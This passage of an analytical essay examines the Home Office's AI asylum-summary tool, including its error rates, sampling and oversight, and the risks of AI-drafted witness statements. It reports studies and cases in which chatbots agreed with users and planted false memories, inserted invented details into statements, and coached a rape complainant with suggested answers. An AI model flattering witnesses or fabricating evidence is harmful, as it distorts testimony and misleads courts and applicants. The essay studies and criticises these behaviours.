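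The test can also be run in reverse, to check whether each statement in the account follows from the summary. This finds every omission, including the harmless ones that keep a summary short, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

### The pilot of the Home Office's tool

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool gives the caseworkers who decide asylum claims a short summary of the applicant's interview transcript, which can be 50 pages or longer. The Home Office tested the tool in two decision-making units in 2024, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Sixty caseworkers used it from May to June and 45 from September to October. In each period, 15 others worked without it.

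| Finding | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster | Times they logged themselves, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without |
| 9% of summaries were inaccurate or had missing information | Technical specialists' review of every summary, total number not given |
| 77% of users said summaries helped them understand the case quickly | 26 survey responses |
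| 65% would continue to use the tool | 26 survey responses |
| 42% said summaries had the right amount of information | 26 survey responses |
| 23% were not fully confident in the summaries | 26 survey responses |
| Decision quality was similar with and without the tool | A sample of decisions, size not given |

The autumn survey drew six replies, and the evaluators left them out. The 23% who lacked full confidence would therefore be six people out of 26. Even if those 26 were a random sample of users, the true share could be from about 11% to 42%. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) repeats a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers in the tests said they had received wrong information from the tool. That figure isn't in the published evaluation, but it is compatible with the 23%, because someone can find a mistake in one summary and still trust most of the others.

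In the pilot, technical specialists, who also check caseworkers' decisions, read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the faulty 9%. The pilot's other results therefore cover only the summaries that passed this check. The 23 minutes also appear to leave out the time the specialists spent on it.

The summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers left these out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said the summaries saved them little time as a result. If each statement had pointed to its source passage, they could have checked a doubtful detail immediately instead of searching through 50 pages.

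### What the 23 minutes and the decision quality show

If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the reviewing time, caseworkers took about 72 minutes per transcript without the tool and 49 with it. theslowai points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that caseworkers spend this time reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that they read the summary instead.

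This objection is a good one, but users' description of the summary as a refresher partly answers it. A caseworker who conducted the interview or read the transcript a week earlier might use the summary to avoid going over everything again, which seems fairly harmless. However, the published results don't show whether caseworkers were doing this or skipping pages they had never read.

The pilot was too small to give strong evidence about decision quality. In the borders inspector's latest report on asylum decisions, *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026) calculated that 54% of decisions met the Home Office's quality standard in the year to October 2025. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 54% to 44%, evaluators would need to assess about 390 decisions in each group. Even if they had assessed every case that caseworkers logged in the pilot, their chance would have been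 roughly 40%. So the tool could have made decisions noticeably worse without evaluators detecting it. The Home Office acknowledged that the numbers were also too small to test fully for different outcomes between groups of applicants, and recommended a larger evaluation after deployment.

### The check on 203 summaries

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. The figures on its accuracy since then come mostly from the Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. The group spent six months collecting freedom of information replies, ministers' letters and answers to parliamentary questions for *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026.

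*Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article by EIN, a network for immigration lawyers and advisers, reports that Home Office experts sampled 203 summaries between April and July. In an initial assessment, 22% of them failed, and in a further assessment, 30 out of 56 failed. theslowai, which quotes the Home Office's reply, gives 139 passes and 45 failures at the initial assessment, which leaves 19 summaries unexplained.

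Open Rights Group describes 22% and 15% of the sampled summaries as unfit for use. The 15% comes from dividing 30 by 203, which makes sense only if the further assessment rechecked summaries from the same batch. The table shows how much the percentage depends on such assumptions. Its last column gives a 95% interval, which is valid only if the experts chose the summaries at random.

| How to read the figures | Failure rate | Interval if random |
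| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 of 203 failed the initial assessment | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| 45 of 184, leaving out the 19 unexplained summaries | 24% | 19% to 31% |
| 30 of 203, if the further assessment rechecked doubtful summaries | 15% | 11% to 20% |
| 30 of 56, if the further assessment used a separate batch | 54% | 41% to 66% |

The Home Office doesn't seem to have explained how the experts chose the 203. Open Rights Group calls the process dip sampling, which usually means inspecting a few items, not necessarily chosen at random. The true failure rate would be lower than any of these figures if managers sent the experts cases that had already caused trouble, and higher if the experts took short, simple interviews to get through more of them.

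According to the same report, experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage is based on an assumed total of about 70,000 cases between April and July, which looks like an overestimate. Tuckett reports that the number of cases awaiting a first decision fell below 50,000 in November 2025, and Open Rights Group itself calculates that caseworkers have been making about 42% fewer decisions a month since April than a year earlier. But even with 40,000 cases, the share would be only 0.5%.

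A random sample of 203 summaries estimates the overall error rate about as well for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000. But checking such a small share is a serious problem for individual applicants, because a faulty summary now reaches the caseworker unless it is among the few that an expert reads first. In the pilot, specialists would have had a chance to remove it.

### Whether the tool got worse

The new failure rates are higher than the pilot's 9%. Open Rights Group calls them "significantly higher", but the two checks may not have measured the same thing.

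In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. According to theslowai, the newer marking criteria don't allow reviewers to fail a summary for an omission. Under the pilot's standard, the failure rate would presumably be even higher than 22%. However, Open Rights Group found the procedure for deciding what counts as a "fail" unclear, and reviewers may have been stricter about other things.

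The cases also differ. The Home Office chose the two pilot units because they were available, not because they were typical, and caseworkers across the country now use the tool. The prompt or the model may have changed too. The failure rate in ordinary use is probably higher than the pilot suggested, but these figures can't show whether the tool got worse, the interviews got harder or the reviewers changed their standards.

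The rule about omissions may be more worrying than the rates. Suppose an applicant describes a political meeting, an arrest there and a month in detention. A summary that mentions only the meeting contains no false statement, so it could pass. Yet the detention may be the main reason to believe the applicant would be in danger if sent back.

The Open Rights Group's complaint about efficiency is less convincing. Besides the fall in decisions, EIN reports that the group found a 29% rise in the average time between interview and decision. These numbers depend on many other things, including how many caseworkers there are, but they do show that saving 23 minutes on one task doesn't guarantee faster decisions.

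### The caseworker's role and the applicant's

The Home Office responds that the tool only assists caseworkers. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers can't use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding. Quality checks also cover whether the caseworker considered every document the applicant submitted. In October, a spokesperson said that AI tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which summarises a story in WIRED magazine.

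If caseworkers do read everything, a bad summary may cause little harm. Critics object that nobody outside the Home Office can tell whether they do, and that the applicant, who is best placed to spot a mistake, never sees the summary. The minister Anna Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell applicants that it has used AI. A caseworker has no memory of the events to compare the summary with, but an applicant who read a one-page summary would probably notice the missing month in detention without rereading the transcript.

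In March 2026, three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, set out the legal case against the tool in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). The opinion also covers a separate tool that searches information about conditions in other countries. Its main arguments about the summaries are these:

- Fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants that it is using AI, explain how, and show them the summary. Not telling them is "likely to be unlawful".
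- Public bodies have a duty to make reasonable enquiries before they act. Here this includes testing the tool's accuracy, its effect on decisions and its risk of bias, and considering alternatives.
- A caseworker who relies on a summary that leaves out relevant evidence may fail to take that evidence into account, which the law requires.
- An inaccurate summary of someone's personal data breaches data protection law, as does denying them the chance to correct it.

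EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that the barristers thought the right to see the AI's output applied most strongly to ACS, because applicants are well placed to correct a summary of what they said.

The barristers were advising a campaign group, based on public information, and no court appears to have ruled on the tool yet. They also complained that they could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. Norris' answer a month later partly deals with that by stating the requirement plainly, but it doesn't deal with their other point, that the Home Office should have technical measures and audits to ensure caseworkers follow it.

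Caseworkers write their private notes after reading the transcript, but they may read the summary first. This is a reason to show applicants the summary even if the Home Office has never shown them caseworkers' notes. The summary is also easy to share because it already exists as a document. Showing it to applicants would take some time, particularly if they need an interpreter, and this would have to come out of the 23 minutes.

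### Inspections and court cases so far

The borders inspector has not yet examined ACS in widespread use. When Tuckett's inspectors gathered their evidence in 2025, only six of the 252 caseworkers who answered that part of their survey had used it. The inspectors did find that some caseworkers had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, and managers said they had dealt with this. So staff may not follow a ban on other tools or a rule about how to use an approved one.

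WIRED reported in October that the inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it was considering. The data protection regulator, the Information Commission, is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell the group how staff use the tools and what training they received. In April, a minister said the department hadn't yet confirmed whether it would publish its data protection assessment (Tapp, 2026, *Asylum*). Open Rights Group says the department has since disclosed only redacted versions.

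Bot Mutiny also mentions a July case in which a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. WIRED didn't say whether either approved tool was involved, so the case is not evidence against ACS, but it does suggest that invented material can get past the officials who are supposed to check it.

### Whether caseworkers would notice a mistake

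The tool does little harm if caseworkers notice its mistakes. Suppose that 15% of summaries are faulty, caseworkers miss half of the faults, and one missed fault in five changes the decision. The tool would then lead to the wrong decision in 1.5% of cases, or for 600 people in 40,000. If caseworkers missed only one fault in ten, 120 people would get the wrong decision. All of these numbers except the 15% are invented, because nobody has measured them.

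The pilot couldn't measure how often caseworkers miss mistakes, because the specialists had removed the summaries they knew were faulty. The evaluators instead interviewed 11 caseworkers about over-reliance, or trusting a tool more than its accuracy justifies. None felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, since people can't report an influence they haven't noticed. The social workers who used AI transcription were similarly confident about their own checking, though several worried about how well their colleagues checked.

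The nearest thing to evidence from daily use is an email inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries, which received seven reports in four months, according to theslowai. If 15% of even 40,000 summaries were unfit, caseworkers would have received about 6,000 unfit summaries. They may not have noticed the problems, or may have relied on the transcript instead. Some may not have known about the inbox or had time to write to it. Seven reports are therefore not a good sign that a tool works well.

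No published experiment appears to have measured how many mistakes caseworkers find when they check a faulty summary against a long asylum transcript. It is discouraging that the phoneticians missed errors in their first rounds of correcting transcripts, even though they were trained listeners who knew to look for them. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) cites research finding that people are more likely to accept AI advice when it confirms their biases. A caseworker who already doubts an applicant might therefore be less likely to question a summary that makes the applicant's story sound unconvincing.

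Omissions are probably the hardest mistakes to notice. A caseworker who reads the summary first will look in the transcript for the things it mentions and may skim the rest. They would eventually discover an invented arrest when they couldn't find it in the transcript, but they would have no reason to search for an arrest that the summary left out.

Caseworkers also have little time for careful checking. In the inspectorate's survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and only about a quarter said they regularly met their targets. Nearly half had received no mentoring. Staff typically leave after about 11 months, so many of the people meant to catch the software's mistakes are still learning to recognise a good decision. Tuckett also found cases where caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers. In those cases, even a perfect check against the transcript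 would miss what the applicant had wanted to add.

An experiment could settle much of this at modest cost:

1. Take closed cases, so that no applicant is at risk, and have experts prepare an accurate summary of each.
2. Plant a known mistake in some of the summaries, such as an invented detail, a missing event or a hedge turned into a certainty.
3. Give caseworkers the full transcript and, at random, no summary, an accurate one or a faulty one. Give half of the summaries source spans.
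4. Keep to normal time limits, and don't tell caseworkers which summaries contain mistakes.
5. Record which mistakes they notice, how long they take and what they decide.

The experiment needs a group without a summary, because people also miss things when they read a 50-page transcript without AI. If caseworkers with an accurate summary notice more relevant facts than those without one, that would be a good argument for the tool. The experiment would also show whether source spans help caseworkers find omissions or just make them trust the summary more.

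### What a proper accuracy test would need

That experiment tests the readers. A separate test of the summaries should begin with people who haven't seen them. Two trained readers would independently list the facts in each transcript that matter to the decision, and a third would settle their disagreements. Anyone who read the summary first might overlook the same things as the software. The results should include how often the two readers agreed, because people tend to agree less about what a summary should include than about whether it is accurate.

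One expert reader is not enough. Tuckett reports that when senior caseworkers checked samples of the technical specialists' work on decisions in the year to October 2025, only 38% of the checks had a satisfactory result. Technical specialists also decided which pilot summaries to remove. For some of the interviews, a bilingual reader should also listen to the original recording, because an accurate summary of a bad translation will repeat its errors.

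The test should weight errors by their consequences. The Home Office could adapt the scale it already has for errors in interviews and decisions. Here is a simplified version, applied to possible summaries of the worker's account.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Would not affect the outcome | "Three inspection forms" instead of two |
| Significant | Seriously weakens the consideration of the case | "When he closed the office door" instead of "whenever" |
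| Critical | Nobody can rely on the outcome | The instruction to change the dates is missing |

An error's severity level depends on the case. A date that is wrong by a day is usually a minor error, but it could be critical if the caseworker compares it with an arrest warrant and concludes that the applicant is lying. Reviewers therefore need to see the whole case. The results should give the number of errors at each level as well as any combined score.

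The Home Office should publish the criteria for marking summaries before the test begins. For the same period, Tuckett's inspectors put the share of satisfactory decisions at 54% and the Home Office put it at 62%, a difference they couldn't reconcile. The department also planned to change the label for some decisions from "unsatisfactory" to "correct decisions with errors". A similar change to the criteria for summaries could make the tool look better without improving it.

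Measuring results for each language and group takes many more summaries than measuring an overall average. If a language accounts for 5% of interviews, a random sample of 203 will include about ten of them. Even if all ten summaries pass, the true failure rate for that language could be as high as about 26%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 15% failure rate in one language and 25% in another, the test would need about 250 summaries in each. Testers could also compare groups by gender, by type of claim, and by whether the applicant has a condition that affects memory. Open Rights Group points out that the pilot's published results don't show how its 9% was spread across nationalities, languages, or simple and complex cases.

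A test covering ten languages would need 2,500 transcripts. With two readers taking 72 minutes each per transcript, that is about 6,000 hours, plus the time to write down and compare their lists. If the tool does save 23 minutes per case, it would save about 15,000 hours over 40,000 cases, so an organisation that expects this saving can spare the time to check whether the summaries are accurate.

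The Home Office will probably need to run such a test more than once. WIRED reported that the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, which the company will retire in January 2027, while Open Rights Group says it runs on the newer GPT-4o. Both models are old, and a current one may well make fewer mistakes, but the 9% and 22% figures would not apply to it. If the Home Office keeps the readers' lists of important facts, it can run each new model on the same transcripts and mark only the new summaries.

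## Asking witnesses to approve AI-written text

A trained reader with the transcript can establish what the worker said, but only the worker knows what they meant by "the same" in the sentence about Sam. This is the best reason to show people the record of their account before anyone relies on it. Asking for their approval also gives them some control over a document that may decide whether they keep a job or stay in a country. They can object if the draft makes an allegation more or less serious than they did.

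A signature is weak evidence that a witness noticed every mistake. The witnesses in the study by Milne and colleagues had all signed police statements that contained errors. A fluent AI draft could make this problem worse. It might change what witnesses remember, or they might notice a doubtful detail but not feel sure enough to dispute it.

### Leading questions and rewritten statements

Suppose the worker never mentioned an email, but a chatbot asks, "What did Mr Cole's email say about the dates?" This is a leading question. If the chatbot instead drafts a statement that begins "On 3 March Mr Cole emailed me", it is rewriting the worker's account. Both introduce an email that may never have existed, but the worker has to try to remember it to answer the question, and can approve the draft just by leaving the sentence as it is.

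The best-known experiment on AI and witnesses tested leading questions. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime and divided them into four groups. One group had no interview. The other three answered a set of questions, five of them misleading, from a survey form, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot that ran on a language model. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with people's answers, so it confirmed their mistakes.

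People who talked to the language model formed more than three times as many false memories immediately afterwards as people who had no interview. According to Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial*, an article in a magazine for Queensland solicitors, people still had those memories a week later and were still confident in them. The language model produced 1.7 times as many false memories as the survey, a plain form with misleading questions. Together, these ratios imply that the form's misleading questions nearly doubled the number of false memories, and that the language model's replies added the rest.

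The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot designed to mislead can distort memory. It is much weaker evidence about neutral questioning by a chatbot, and it didn't test rewriting. No human interviewer asked the same questions, so the results can't show whether a person would have distorted memory less. The model is long out of date, although newer ones still tend to agree with their users.

### Writing a statement with GPT

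In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of a witness with a draft. They showed 28 people a silent 36-second surveillance video of what seems to be a shop robbery. Someone in a helmet enters, people fall down and a bottle rolls across the floor, but no weapon is clearly visible. Fifteen minutes later, each participant wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4.

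Thirteen people used ordinary GPT-4 in any way they liked. The other 15 used a version with instructions based on a guide for investigators. This version asked open questions about whatever the person had already mentioned, such as "What color was the vehicle?" rather than "Was the vehicle red?" An hour later, everyone took a 50-question test on the video and rated their impressions of it.

| Measure | Ordinary GPT-4 | GPT-4 with open questions |
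| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers out of 50 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Sympathy for the intruder (from 3 to 21) | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Link between how clearly people thought they understood the event and their test score | No significant link | Correlation of 0.55 |

Open questions didn't improve people's factual memory much, if at all. The groups were so small that the true difference could be about three questions in either direction.

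Zhou and colleagues suggest that ordinary GPT may have made people judge the intruder more harshly, but they compared the groups on four kinds of impression and found a significant difference on only one. If the two versions had identical effects, chance would produce at least one difference that large about one time in six. No group wrote without AI, so even if the difference is real, ordinary GPT may have made people harsher or the open questions may have made them milder.

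The interviews afterwards are more informative about approval. Some people submitted a statement written entirely by GPT, while others wrote their own and used GPT only to polish the language. People who used ordinary GPT noticed when it mentioned sounds, because the video was silent. They were much less sure about plausible details, such as how many people there were or the colour of people's clothes, and tended to blame their own memory. One suspected that GPT had added some details but left them in, "because I wasn't too sure, I just didn't know how to correct it".

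A witness in that position might well have signed a statement containing the phrase "no obstructions to my view", which the Hertfordshire tool once invented. Open questions don't entirely prevent this either. A participant in the other group took the lack of a correction from GPT as confirmation, even though GPT had not seen the video, explaining that "it didn't say I was wrong after I said it".

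Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle whether reading an altered draft of their account changes people's memories. People would record an account, read either a faithful or an altered draft of it, and later take a memory test. The nearest evidence comes from research on opinions. Zhou and colleagues cite a large study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of an issue. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and what they said they believed, and most of them didn't notice its influence. Memories of an event may be harder to shift than opinions, particularly for someone who was there.

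### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

English courts have long allowed other people to draft a witness's statement. Dolan and Hill explain that police officers and lawyers may do so if the text accurately reflects the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and the witness reads it, or hears it read, before signing it as true. In the civil courts, the statement should also be in the witness's own words as far as practicable.

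In February 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, asked whether AI required new rules. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposed that lawyers who prepare witness statements for trial should declare that they haven't used AI to generate the content. The declaration would also rule out using AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Lawyers could still use AI to transcribe an interview or correct spelling.

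The working group saw a problem with relying only on lawyers to be careful. An AI-assisted statement could mislead the court unless lawyers have to keep notes or a recording of the interview. But the proposal was for a declaration rather than a duty to keep the recording.

The working group published an update on the consultation in June, according to Dechert. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) reports that respondents largely agreed that documents containing lawyers' arguments needed no new rules, but disagreed about witness statements. Some worried that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" without anyone noticing at first. The working group replied that many of these concerns were not new, and that statements of truth and cross-examination might already be enough.

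By its final report in October, the working group had decided that witnesses of fact, who describe events rather than give expert opinion, should have to declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). Carolino (2026) notes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the declaration would not ban any particular tool, because the working group cares about the effect on the evidence, not the software.

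The new wording is broader in one way and possibly narrower in another. The table gives a plausible reading of how each version would apply if the worker's complaint reached a civil court.

| What the AI does | February's wording | October's wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribes the worker's interview accurately | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Changes "he cut my shifts" to "he reduced my hours" | Not allowed, because it rephrases the evidence | Unclear, because the substance may be the same |
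| Changes "after that" to "because of that" | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Asks the worker a leading question, but writes nothing | Probably allowed | Probably not allowed if the answer goes into the statement |

Lawyers are unsure which uses of AI count as influencing a witness statement. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports concerns that even routine preparation and research could count.

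A more basic objection is that witnesses may not know whether AI has influenced them. The participant who couldn't tell which details GPT had added could not have made this declaration confidently, and most of the people in the study by Jakesch and colleagues would presumably have made it sincerely and been wrong. The declaration is still useful because it may discourage people from asking a chatbot to improve their story, and it gives the other side's lawyer an obvious question to ask. But it can't replace a recording of what the witness said before the AI was involved.

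These are only recommendations, and the committee responsible for civil procedure would have to introduce them as rules, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The working group's remit did not cover people without a lawyer, although they are probably among the most likely to ask a chatbot for help. The final report calls for urgent work on guidance for them.

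### Stricter rules in New South Wales

Since early 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales has prohibited the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, or to alter or rephrase a witness's evidence. These documents must also state that nobody used AI in this way. The English proposal of February listed the same prohibited changes, including "altering" and "rephrasing", in almost the same words.

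A ban on rephrasing is easier to apply than a test of influence, because people usually know whether they asked a chatbot to reword something. But it also forbids harmless help. For example, a worker who writes in a second language might ask a model to correct the grammar of "he cut me the shifts", which would change only the wording.

Australia's Federal Court requires disclosure when AI has summarised or analysed material that a witness relies on. No Australian court has yet dealt with a witness who rehearsed with a chatbot, as Proctor points out, but an English court has.

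### The complainant who prepared with a chatbot

The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) concerns a rape trial in Lewes in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. In cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant about where they had been at one point in the evening. The complainant came back the next day with screenshots from their cloud storage, and the defence asked to see everything on the complainant's phone. The trial judge ordered a full download.

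Two documents came to light containing a summary of the complainant's account and 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, each with a suggested answer. The complainant said they had put material into AI to prepare for court. The chatbot wrote in its introduction that it would show them "how strong and consistent your account actually is".

In England, people may explain to a witness how a trial works but may not rehearse the witness's evidence. The trial judge decided that the documents amounted to coaching, whether a machine or a person had written them. He stopped the case because he concluded that a fair trial had become impossible.

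On 4 June 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and directed a retrial. Nobody disputed on appeal that the documents were coaching, but the judges thought a trial could deal with the problem. The complainant's main evidence was a police video interview, recorded soon after they first reported the allegation and apparently years before they used AI. There were also text messages from the time. The jury would therefore only need to consider whether the chatbot had affected the complainant's answers in cross-examination.

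The judges also thought that coaching by AI could be easier to deal with than coaching by a person, which usually happens in private. Here the jury could read everything the chatbot had suggested. This is a good point, but only half of the conversation was available, since the judges said they didn't know what the complainant had typed. If a suggested answer mentions a locked door, the chatbot may have repeated the complainant's own words or added the detail itself, and the answer looks the same in both cases.

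In its judgment, the Court of Appeal said that all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare to give evidence, and that a court might have to consider excluding their evidence in an extreme case. It relied on a 2005 case about witness training, in which the judges warned that an honest witness may change the emphasis of their evidence to fit a version that seems more accurate. A witness could do the same after reading a polished draft of their own statement.

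Telling clients to avoid AI may not achieve much by itself. Proctor doubts it will work, and describes the complainant as a stressed lay person who turned to a free tool for help. It seems more useful to explain the risk at the first interview and to offer the permitted kind of preparation, so that frightened people have another source of help.

An early record also mattered in the case of the officer who had Copilot write a victim's statement. According to Dolan and Hill, the judges called the officer's conduct "deplorable" but did not change the sentence. They were satisfied that the AI had not made up the facts the sentencing judge relied on, such as the attacker's balaclava, because the victim had given all of them in her interview. The judges could not have known this if Copilot's draft had been the only record.

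### Why drafts and prompts may have to come out

That case also shows why the other side may want to see the prompts. A reader might have suspected from the style that someone had polished the victim's statement, but only the prompt revealed that the officer had asked for the highest possible sentence. Earlier drafts can show where a detail came from. If "emailed" appears in the first AI draft but not in the recording, the defence can argue that the witness took that detail from the software. Drafts can also protect a witness, and Proctor advises law firms to keep the first one in case they need to show that nobody invented anything during editing.

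Disclosure can be very intrusive for a complainant. The Court of Appeal warned that people who allege sexual offences may expose more of their online activity to investigation if they use AI, and may put personal information where they never expected it to go. A conversation with a chatbot may be more personal than a draft statement. In the Lewes case, the chatbot said the night was hard to go over and advised the complainant to have someone with them. People might tell a chatbot like that about their fears, their health or their doubts about going to court, and a defence barrister could then read what they said.

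In England, investigators shouldn't search a complainant's phone routinely. They need a reasonable line of enquiry and must keep the search proportionate. The judges in the Lewes case were concerned about the breadth of the order to download everything, although they accepted that it had produced highly relevant documents. A narrower order might have covered only material about the complainant's whereabouts and any preparation for giving evidence. But nobody knew about the AI documents before the download, so a search limited to whereabouts alone could easily have missed them.

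Confidentiality between lawyers and clients may not help either. Dechert notes that using AI has already cost a party that protection in American proceedings.

An organisation can reduce this risk for the people it interviews by supplying the drafting tool and keeping a separate log for each statement. The other side can then examine the log without searching the person's phone. Before the person types anything, the organisation should explain who may read the log, because many people treat a text box as private.

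### Safer ways to ask

The most important step is to record the person's account before any software asks a question or writes a draft. The recording can't undo the influence of a chatbot the person has already talked to, but it lets everyone compare later versions with the original account. The investigator should keep the recording even after the person signs, because the signed text may contain words the software chose.

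Each person's record should also come from a separate session. Proctor warns that a tool with access to one witness's statement may use it when drafting another's, and that office assistants such as Copilot can often read every file the user can. If Sam's draft contains phrases from the worker's, Mr Cole could reasonably suspect that the two had agreed on a story.

The worker should see each drafted claim beside their own words, with the full transcript available so that they can look for omissions. A worker who sees only the claim will tend to judge whether it sounds right, and fluent sentences usually do. Seeing the original as well lets them check whether the two mean the same thing, which is easier to judge.

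The investigator's wording matters too. It is easy to say yes to "Is this correct?", especially for an employee facing the employer's investigator. Asking "What would you change, and what is missing?" implies that something may be wrong. The experiment with GPT-4 is weak support for open questions, since they didn't raise anyone's test score. The case for them comes mostly from older research on how wording affects witnesses. For example, in a 1974 study by Loftus and Palmer, which Zhou and colleagues cite, asking about cars that "smashed" instead of "hit" changed what people remembered. Even open questions can encourage guessing if they ask for more detail than a witness has, so "I don't know" should always be acceptable.

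The log should distinguish between different kinds of change. Here are four that might come up when the worker reads a draft.

| Original words | AI draft | The worker's response | What the log should contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Whenever he closed the office door" | "When he closed the office door" | "I said whenever." | A corrected drafting error, which the recording confirms |
| "He had done the same to her" | "He had cut Sam's shifts" | "I meant the dates, not the shifts." | The original words, with the worker's explanation and its date |
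| "On 3 March" | "On 3 March" | "It might have been the 4th." | New evidence, with both versions kept |
| "After that he cut my shifts" | "He cut my shifts to punish me" | "Yes, that's right." | Agreement with a reason that the software suggested |

The worker corrects the record in the first row and changes the account in the third. If both appear in the log as "edits", Mr Cole can't see that the worker has become less sure of the date, and the worker may look inconsistent for correcting a typing error. Memories change for many innocent reasons, including trauma, so the new version of the account should have its own date and not overwrite the old one.

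The last row needs the most care, because the worker has approved an accusation that they didn't make in the interview, though they may have meant it. The investigator should go back to the original words, ask "Why do you think he cut your shifts?" and record the answer in full. The worker's reply may be less reliable because they have seen the draft, and a later reader can use the log to take that into account.

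Nobody should plant a mistake in the draft to test whether a witness is reading carefully, because the witness might miss it and later remember it as something that happened. Planting mistakes is a reasonable way to test caseworkers on closed cases.
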